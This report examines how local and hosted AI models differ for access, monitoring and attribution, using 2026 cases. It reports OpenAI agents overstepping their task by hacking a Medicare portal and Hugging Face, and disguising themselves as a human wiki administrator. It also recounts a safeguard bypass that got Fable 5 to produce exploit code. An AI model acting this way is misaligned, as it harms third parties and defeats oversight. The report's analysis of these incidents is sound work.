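In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) also consider AI's energy use unsustainable. The group, which includes researchers from universities, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, wants compact models that rival frontier ones and run on local devices. But it also wants more efficient data centers, and aims to make training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. Much of the gain would come from placing memory and processors closer together, which would help both large and small models.

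The strongest reply to the energy argument is that data centers can run small models too. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, storing a model's parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 reduced energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A provider can do this as easily as a laptop owner, and can then save much more energy by batching requests. An energy shortage is therefore a good reason to use a smaller model, but usually not to run it at home.

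Small models might not reduce total energy use. Belova and colleagues concede that if small models made AI 90% cheaper to run, new uses such as always-on assistants would absorb much of the saving. Their examples of a farmer in rural Kenya and a technician in an underground factory make a better case for local models. Neither can rely on an internet connection, so a model on a phone would be useful to them even if it used more energy than a hosted one.

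## Sudden loss of access to a frontier model

Customers who pay enough can usually keep access to a frontier model through a price rise or a shortage. In June 2026, however, a government order left Anthropic's customers without the company's two newest models, regardless of what they could pay.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was generally available. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted cyber defense partners, called Project Glasswing, could use it.

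At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on such grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

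The directive cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave access to nothing unusual. It later tested eight other models, including its cheap Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took away a capability that foreigners could still get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted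 a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

Some observers suspected a political motive. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) notes that President Trump had called Anthropic a radical left company, and suggests that foreign customers were unintended victims of a domestic dispute.

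On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more coding requests that are harmless and sends them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some users got Fable 5 back for only part of their work.

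### Reactions of allied governments

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." In France's National Assembly, the deputy Paul Midy asked how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). Politicians who agree on little else, including France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders, called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

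Sovereignty here means being able to keep using AI without a foreign government's permission. The European Union had already launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, before Anthropic released Fable 5. A White House spokesman replied to the critics that the administration was balancing innovation with national security concerns that also affected allies.

### What customers did

Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, predicted that the order could greatly increase the use of open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The available data cover June, when Fable 5 was offline for more than half the month, and July, when it was back. They show growth in open-weight use but little sign that the suspension caused it.

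| Measure | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 61% | 65% |
| Anthropic's share of tokens on the gateway | 32% | 30% |
| Open-weight share of tokens on the gateway | 29% | 36% |
| US businesses paying Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| AI-buying US businesses that use model-serving platforms | 5.8% | 6.1% |

The gateway figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The business figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp treats the use of model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, as a rough proxy for open-weight use. In June, 93.2% of the businesses on those platforms also paid Anthropic, so most were adding models rather than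 leaving Anthropic.

The timing also makes the suspension a less likely cause of the shift to open-weight models. Open-weight models had 28.4% of the gateway's tokens on June 24, twelve days after the order, and 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Most of the increase thus came after Fable 5 returned. Two strong open-weight models also came out, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July, and both were much cheaper than Fable 5.

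Vercel's data don't show whether Fable 5 lost customers while it was unavailable, because Vercel doesn't give the share of June's teams that returned. When the model came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work came back with different customers. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days before the order, so few teams had tried it. If 100 teams used it in June, and all of them came back and another 900 joined in July, nine in ten of July's users would be new even though nobody had left.

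Fable 5's short time on sale is another reason to expect little from any of these data. It had reached only 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, and Opus stayed online throughout, so most of Anthropic's customers could carry on as before.

The largest gap in the evidence is data on the people the order was aimed at. Ramp's data covers American businesses, and Vercel doesn't break its data down by country. Nobody seems to have published usage data from those weeks for European or Canadian customers.

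### Plans and contracts abroad

France made the most concrete promises. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI and a single assistant for about a million state employees, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*. Between 2023 and 2025, the state's digital directorate, the ministries and the public employment agency together committed far less to AI, €53.6 million, according to *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by the state inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA.

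Yet the assistant was not a response to the cut-off. In April, Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) already described a plan to equip 10,000 civil servants and eventually all 5.7 million. The inspectorates found the state's assistant still limited to 10,000 testers. The rollout to a million people should cost about €700,000, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, a very small part of the €655 million. The suspension may have sped up the plan or made it easier to fund.

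France's budget minister also said the government would hire only "sovereign" AI providers such as Mistral and exclude OpenAI, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral's 1GW Bet*, which cites Reuters. Such a rule could move a lot of spending, but the minister was describing future purchases.

In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced a scheme in which companies commit for several years to computing capacity that Mistral will build in Europe. Participants include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel technology company Amadeus. Mistral gave no amounts, so it is unclear how much business is moving. Its revenue was also growing fast before June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that revenue passed an annual rate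 of $400 million in 2025 and was on course for more than $1 billion by the end of 2026. About 40% of that revenue comes from outside Europe, where European sovereignty is presumably a weaker reason to buy.

Nolan also reports that the suspension accelerated a shift toward systems that let companies swap one model for another, but gives no figures. A survey that Birchall cites suggests that concerns about cost and performance might limit the response. In Britain, 46% of organizations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, while 43% said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty.

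### What protects a user

A backup helps only if the event that cuts off the main model doesn't also cut off the backup. The following table compares four arrangements for a company outside the United States.

| Arrangement | US order against one model | US order against all American closed models | Provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed model through several cloud companies | Loses the model | Loses the model | Keeps working |
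| Closed models from several American developers | Keeps a substitute | Loses everything | Keeps a substitute |
| Open-weight model hosted in the user's country | Keeps working | Keeps working | Works again at another host |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |

Buying one closed model from several sellers protects customers much less than it seems to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resold Fable 5, and it became unavailable from all three. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised the cloud companies' customers access "as quickly as possible".

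Mistral's offer of GLM-5.2 is an example of the third arrangement. Mistral, a French company, runs the Chinese model in Europe, and neither the US government nor Z.ai can withdraw its copy. Mistral still depends partly on the United States because its new data centers use Nvidia chips. The US government could stop further deliveries, but the installed chips would keep working.

In this table, whether a model stays available depends on who controls its weights, not on its size. Claude Haiku 4.5 is cheap and probably fairly small, but the same kind of order could have removed it just as quickly because customers have no copy. GLM-5.2 would have stayed available even though it is very large.

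A small company that wants to run its own copy of a model without a host has to choose a small model. Kimi K3 needs at least eight machines with eight graphics chips each, according to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* (2026). Mistral's Ministral 3 models run on one chip.

### When the supply of open weights stops

A developer that has published one model's weights can still keep the next model closed. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba released three closed models within three days in the spring, and describes this as a break with the company's open-weight tradition. Alibaba still went on publishing the weights of some models, including a very large one.

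Many users depend on developers' decisions to publish model weights. Taipei Times (2026) describes Qwen as the most widely used base for smaller adapted models, including those behind Singapore's government AI work. If all developers stopped publishing weights and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best open models would fall from about four months behind the best closed models to about sixteen months behind after a year.

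Beijing could also order Chinese developers to stop releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted this since early 2025. But the releases have continued, and in July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights that month, a day ahead of schedule. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains Beijing's support for open models partly as a hedge against US export bans on computing hardware. This gives Beijing a reason to keep allowing releases, though it might still restrict the most dangerous models.

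The US government has also considered restricting American access to Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department weighed putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a license. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 revived the idea. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models. The administration had also considered an order that would let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites a source close to the government who expected procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure instead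 of a formal ban.

Nearly 200 American startups objected to broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse.

A rule aimed at American hosts could do more than the June suspension to move AI use onto local machines. It would take away the cheap hosted versions of Kimi and GLM, but anyone who had the files could still run them. Large companies would probably also obey a ban on local use, but enforcing one against individuals would be very hard. Only use of the smaller Chinese models could move to local machines. Most users of the larger ones would have to go back to American models, most of them hosted.

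### Short outages and lasting bans

The June suspension lasted 19 days, which was too short to justify much new hardware, especially with Opus 4.8 available immediately. If H100s are suitable, 64 of them would be enough to run Kimi K3. At October's average rent of $2.74 an hour each, they would cost about $80,000 for 19 days and $1.5 million for a year, and hardly anyone would pay for a year to cover such a short outage.

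But users don't know at the start of an outage how long it will last. A cheap precaution is to test a second model in advance and keep a copy of its weights. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each fit on a two-terabyte drive. Users could rent chips to run the model later if a ban turned out to be permanent, and the copy would also be useful if the developer stopped publishing weights.

The next order might last longer, because it might not affect Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off only foreign users, and its American customers would then have less reason to press for a quick solution.

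A lasting ban on American frontier models would make large investments worthwhile, but most of the money would probably go into data centers, which many users could share and which could run models far too large for a laptop. There is already some evidence for this in Mistral's contracts and in China, where most AI use still appears to be hosted after years of chip controls.

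## What a provider can see and stop, and what is lost with local models

If users replace a banned frontier model with one in another data center, a company can still read their requests, but not if they switch to a model on their own machines. How much this matters depends on how much misuse providers catch and whether anyone else could catch it.

### How a provider watches its users

Customers of a hosted model need an account, which usually links their requests to an email address, a payment method and an internet address. Software that calls the model identifies its account with a secret code called an API key. The provider can then look at many requests together, which often reveals more than any single one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. A request to translate a flirtatious message looks harmless,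 but the same network also had ChatGPT write daily reports with the amount to take from each victim, and a few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

A provider processes every request but doesn't have to keep a record of it. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for developers was to keep logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Short retention protects privacy, but an investigator who gets a tip two months after a request may find no logs to examine.

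Nobody can read millions of conversations, so automatic filters screen them first. When misuse is rare, even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter flags 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose thousands of innocent customers.

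People therefore have to check the serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators study the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts.

Providers also pass information to authorities. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it on their services. Governments can also request customer data, and Anthropic has published half-yearly reports on such requests.

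Finally, a provider can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model too flattering, and users got the earlier version back without doing anything. Fable 5's users got Anthropic's new filter the same way after the June suspension. Anthropic has also added stronger safeguards against dangerous biological research to its latest models, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

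### What monitoring caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations. It used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild any that was recognized.

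Anthropic banned accounts, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considered that appropriate. But some operations had already done serious damage. The Russian group, for example, had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Monitoring can cut an operation short and help victims respond, but it often doesn't prevent the first theft.

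Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and says strong safeguards greatly limit what Mythos can do in an attack. The safeguards may well be part of the explanation, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period, and Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners.

Criminals also have ways around the account system. One activist hacker used stolen API keys for a month to attack European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners. To the provider, such an attack appears to come from a legitimate customer. A separate criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

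A refusal may only send the user to another model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterward became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports by the user mentioned locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm that they were used. OpenAI learned about the local models only because the user returned to ChatGPT for editing, and it would have seen none of this activity if the user had worked entirely with local models.

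### What threat reports can't show

Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because it had enough detail about them. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many malicious accounts it missed. Suppose, for simplicity, that it caught only these 832. If that was half of all malicious accounts, it missed another 832. If it was 5%, it missed about 15,800, and its published cases could still look the same.

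A provider could roughly estimate how many malicious accounts it has by comparing independent sources. If filters found 100 malicious accounts and outside tips identified 50, with 10 on both lists, the filters caught a fifth of the accounts in the tips. If they also caught a fifth of all malicious accounts, there would be about 500 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous criminals are more likely to appear on both lists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish such a comparison.

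The published cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and both Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from showing that their monitoring works. Evidence of harm is often weak. OpenAI inferred from the Cambodian scammers' own messages that they might be taking thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify this. The reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but they don't include a success rate.

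### Who holds the controls

The table compares the three ways of running a model.

| Question | Closed model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model hosted by another company | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | The developer | The host, if it keeps any | The user or the user's organization, if anyone |
| Who can refuse service? | The developer | Each host, for its own customers | Nobody outside, once the user has the file |
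| Who can correct a fault? | The developer, for everyone | The host, for its own customers | Whoever runs the model |

When Mistral hosts GLM-5.2, for example, Z.ai doesn't automatically see the requests and can't ban Mistral's customers. If Z.ai discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make Mistral or anyone else install it. Mistral can replace the model for all its customers at once. The fault would remain in other copies, and probably in many models derived from them, until each was corrected separately.

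Other hosts vary in how closely they watch their customers. In 2025, Amazon stated in its documentation for Bedrock, which hosts other companies' models, that automatic filters checked for abuse, that nobody reviewed prompts or answers, and that the service stored neither. Such a host can block a request and notice an account that often triggers the filters. But without stored messages, it could hardly reconstruct a scam from months of conversation, as OpenAI did.

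OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, said that year that it stored prompts only if customers agreed. Customers could also choose only hosts that kept no data. This appeals to law firms, but it also suits scammers. A customer who rents whole chips and runs a model on them is even harder to monitor, because the chips' owner normally sees how busy they are but not what the model writes.

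Hosts also have less reason to monitor than developers do. They compete on price, and human review teams are expensive. A customer banned by one host can buy the same model from another. Hosts of open-weight models seem to publish little like OpenAI's or Anthropic's threat reports, so outsiders can't tell how hard they look for misuse or how much they find.

Sometimes customers don't know which company sees their requests. Anthropic describes a group that claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The customers believed they were using a monitored service, but they were giving their data to criminals, whose software also stole their login details.

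When people run a model locally, no outside company is involved. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models without the monitoring that cloud services make possible. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards, which can take only minutes according to a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Gomes cites. Researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models that customers were allowed to modify, but the provider can still screen those models' output and shut them down.

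An organization that runs a local model can still supervise its use. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers, for example, can log its employees' requests, block some of them and switch the model off. It may watch its staff more closely than an outside provider would. The gap in oversight is widest for individuals and for organizations that intend to do harm.

People who use local models usually still need other services to affect anyone else. The campaign against Takaichi needed social media accounts, and by the user's own count the platforms removed almost 200 of them within days. The posts that OpenAI found got almost no attention. In another case, ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to one prompt from a Russian-linked user, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57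 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Access to a large audience mattered far more than access to a model, and social media companies can still cut off that access.

### The record of image generators

Image generators have run on private computers for years, so they offer the longest record of misuse with no provider involved. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, has monitored AI-made material since early 2023. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that people who make such images still prefer open models. Analysts saw offenders warn one another against cloud services because of surveillance, stored data and the risk of being traced. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services.

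This is some of the best available evidence that provider monitoring deters people. It also shows that people who want to avoid monitoring will choose a local model when one is good enough. Open models lag several months behind the best hosted ones, but these users still find them attractive.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The IWF also identified 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

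The counts are less steady over a longer period. A British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives a total of more than 15,000 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. The IWF counted 8,029 in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them images. If these figures use the same definitions, the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that annual totals can vary widely because one web page may contain many images.

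The figures can't show how much local models contributed to the increase. The IWF doesn't separate images made with local models from other images, and it says some companies launched image tools without adequate safeguards. It also can't see images that stay on private devices or move through encrypted networks, and it thinks the true scale is larger than its figures.

Police and lawmakers can still act when a model runs locally. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for child abuse imagery. The offence did not take effect as soon as the Act became law. It covers programs, files and online services, so it applies wherever the generator runs. It doesn't target developers of general-purpose models, and companies that unknowingly store a prohibited generator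 can avoid liability by removing it promptly once they find out.

Police can also target the sites where offenders meet. People who trade models or images have to contact one another, which exposes them to investigators even if their models run offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 specially adapted models on a single forum. The Act makes it a crime to run or moderate a site intending to facilitate child abuse.

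Border officers will be able to make travelers unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect the travelers of carrying abuse imagery. A scan takes about 15 seconds, but it only recognizes images already in a police database, so it would miss newly generated ones. If a traveler refuses the scan without a good reason, officers can seize the device for a full examination, which might find newly generated images. In an earlier voluntary trial, 70% of the 44 devices officers examined produced useful intelligence, but the sample is too small to predict the results of regular use.

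Laws elsewhere are weaker. As of March 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically against such generators, and a district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images. The European Union was still negotiating a ban.

The last chance to build protections into an open-weight model is before its release. Britain is giving bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) a legal way to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material, and the IWF wants binding rules that require companies to build systems that can't. Ministers could also extend existing online safety duties to providers of AI services, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. This would help with hosted tools but do little about a model that someone has already downloaded.

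Local language models may be harder to police than image generators adapted to make abuse images. Abuse images are illegal in themselves, so finding one on a computer is evidence of a crime, whereas a persuasive email or piece of code may be legal until someone uses it to steal from a company. Lawmakers can also ban the adapted image generators because they serve no legitimate purpose, but general language models have legitimate uses. When someone misuses a local language model, police will usually have to start from the victim and work backward.

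### Harms between agents

Some harms arise only when agents that work for different people interact. A provider sees the messages its own customer's agent sends and receives, but not the other agent's instructions or what that agent does elsewhere. If both agents run locally, no provider sees any of this.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. Agents with compatible goals can fail to coordinate, as when two delivery robots block each other. Agents with different goals can get into damaging conflicts. Agents can also collude against other people's interests, for example by keeping prices high.

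Harm can occur even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because it planned to buy the book from the first seller if it got an order. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The price peaked above $23 million, which would take about 55 rounds from a starting price of $50. The mistake was harmless because nobody bought the book, but agents that can spend money might keep buying as such a price rose.

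A safety filter on either program would have flagged nothing, because each rule was reasonable on its own. Amazon was better placed to notice the problem because it could see both prices. The operator of a market, payment network or messaging service may often be better placed to spot these harms than the provider of any one model.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that very general abilities might first appear in a network of specialized agents, even if no single agent has them. Testing one model at a time could then miss the danger. They propose that agents trade with one another inside controlled markets that keep auditable records, track reputations and have human oversight.

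Such a market could include local agents without monitoring everything on their owners' computers, because it would need to track only their identities and their dealings with others. But harmful agents could stay outside it, so the idea works best if banks, shops and other useful partners refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The evidence for these risks still comes mostly from theory, experiments and simpler software, and it doesn't show how common the failures will be among today's agents.

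A single operator can also spread one project across several models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned increasingly appeared to do this. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Each company sees only its part of the work, which may look innocent. Sharing intelligence helps providers recognize the whole project, but if part of it runs on a local model, no provider can see or share that part.

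### The case for models that nobody watches

The same monitoring that exposed a Chinese influence campaign could expose a dissident if a provider cooperated with a repressive government. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A provider can promise not to misuse records of these conversations, but employees, hackers and courts may still get access to them. A local model can work without creating these records on someone else's computer.

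Local models also reduce the power of a few companies to decide what everyone may ask. Gomes is especially concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips needed for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has about 15%. In most other countries, foreign companies provide monitored frontier models under foreign rules.

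Central control has practical risks as well. A bad update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one, and the June suspension cut off every customer at once. A downloaded model stays the same, which is useful for a hospital that has tested one version and doesn't want it to change overnight, but the hospital also has to install any corrections itself.

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would push people toward less visible systems. As evidence, in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that bans are hard to enforce, but most such tools are presumably hosted, so providers can still see their use even if employers can't. The image generators are a more direct test and point to a different cause, because offenders chose local models to escape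 surveillance when open models were freely available. Gomes proposes building checks into chips so that authorities could verify what a computer runs wherever it is. But computers without these checks would remain in use for years, and the checks could take away much of the privacy that makes local models attractive.

A single small model is weak, which is the strongest reason not to worry too much about it. It runs slowly on a laptop and often fails at long tasks, so it is a poor tool for the kind of operation that Anthropic disrupted.

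This protection is temporary and doesn't cover every harm. Making abusive images never required a frontier model. The cyberattacks Anthropic described used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not its most capable models. If models that run on consumer hardware keep trailing the frontier as closely as they have so far, attackers could run some of those operations on private machines within a year or two. A provider that discovers a new kind of attack today therefore has limited time to warn likely victims before attackers can carry it out on local models, which no provider monitors.

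## Tracing an incident to a model, an operator and a developer

To attribute an incident, investigators have to notice that an AI was involved, identify the model, find the operator, learn what the operator asked for, and decide which developer's choices mattered. The evidence for each step depends on where the model ran.

| Question | Evidence with a hosted model | Evidence with a local model |
|---|---|---|
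| Was an AI involved? | The victim's records and the provider's logs | The victim's records |
| Which model was it? | The provider's logs | The operator's machine, or clues in the text |
| Who was the operator? | Account, payment details, internet address | Internet address, accounts on other services |
| What did the operator ask for? | Stored prompts, if the provider kept them | Files on the operator's machine, or the operator's word |
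| Which developer's choices mattered? | The developer's records of training and safeguards | The same records, but the operator may have changed the model since |

Investigators don't always need to identify the model, the operator and the developer. Police can catch a fraudster through a bank transfer without learning which model wrote the emails. But a developer can't fix a fault in a model that nobody has identified.

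It can be hard to tell whether an AI was involved at all, because agents sometimes pose as people and people sometimes pose as agents. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They edited it from an account whose name matched a human administrator's except for one letter, a Cyrillic "е". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity.

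### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

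| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
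| September 24 | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its records were detailed enough that it could tell the agency the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or kept a way back in.

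Attribution was unusually easy here because OpenAI had developed the model, run it and set the task. One company could answer all five questions. If a customer had been running the agent, OpenAI would also have had to match its logs to an account, and only the customer might have known the reason for the request.

A developer can also use its records to distinguish between models that outsiders can't examine. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face*, reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concludes that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so it could still run further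 tests on it.

But records help only if someone searches them. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the agency. Its apology for how it handled the breach, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), begins the account of the discovery with the Hugging Face intrusion in July. That suggests the intrusion prompted the search, and that no alarm had led OpenAI to the breach in June.

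The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. But 83 of the 97 days before the public announcement had already passed when OpenAI sent the email.

Services Australia began investigating only after reading that email, so it depended on the company responsible for the breach to report it. The agency could confirm the vulnerability itself, but a breach becomes harder to check as time passes. If a website keeps its access logs for 60 days, for example, the logs from the day of the breach are gone by the time a warning arrives 83 days later. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when the prime minister announced the breach, he said only that no personal information was believed to have been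 accessed "at this stage".

Other incidents also involved delays. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

### What outsiders found without the logs

Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce and elsewhere traced some of the same activity from public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines about 30,000 scans on a service that checks web addresses for security risks. Agents had used the service to get around access restrictions, which left a public record of their requests.

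The trail included attempts to hack three data providers. Cable and colleagues linked two of the attempts, on Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the agents that had used the German wiki. Both sets of agents had the same targets and similar tactics, and the scanning and the wiki activity collapsed on the same day.

This kind of evidence can show that two sets of requests probably came from the same source, but it can't identify that source. The source is known here because OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on private machines, researchers could have grouped the requests in the same way, but there might have been no company to confirm where they came from.

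The public trail was also incomplete. The scans it contains of the Australian health institute date from June 20 and 21, after the Medicare breach, so they probably come from a different run. Cable and colleagues found no successful hack, but they couldn't rule out one that left no public scan.

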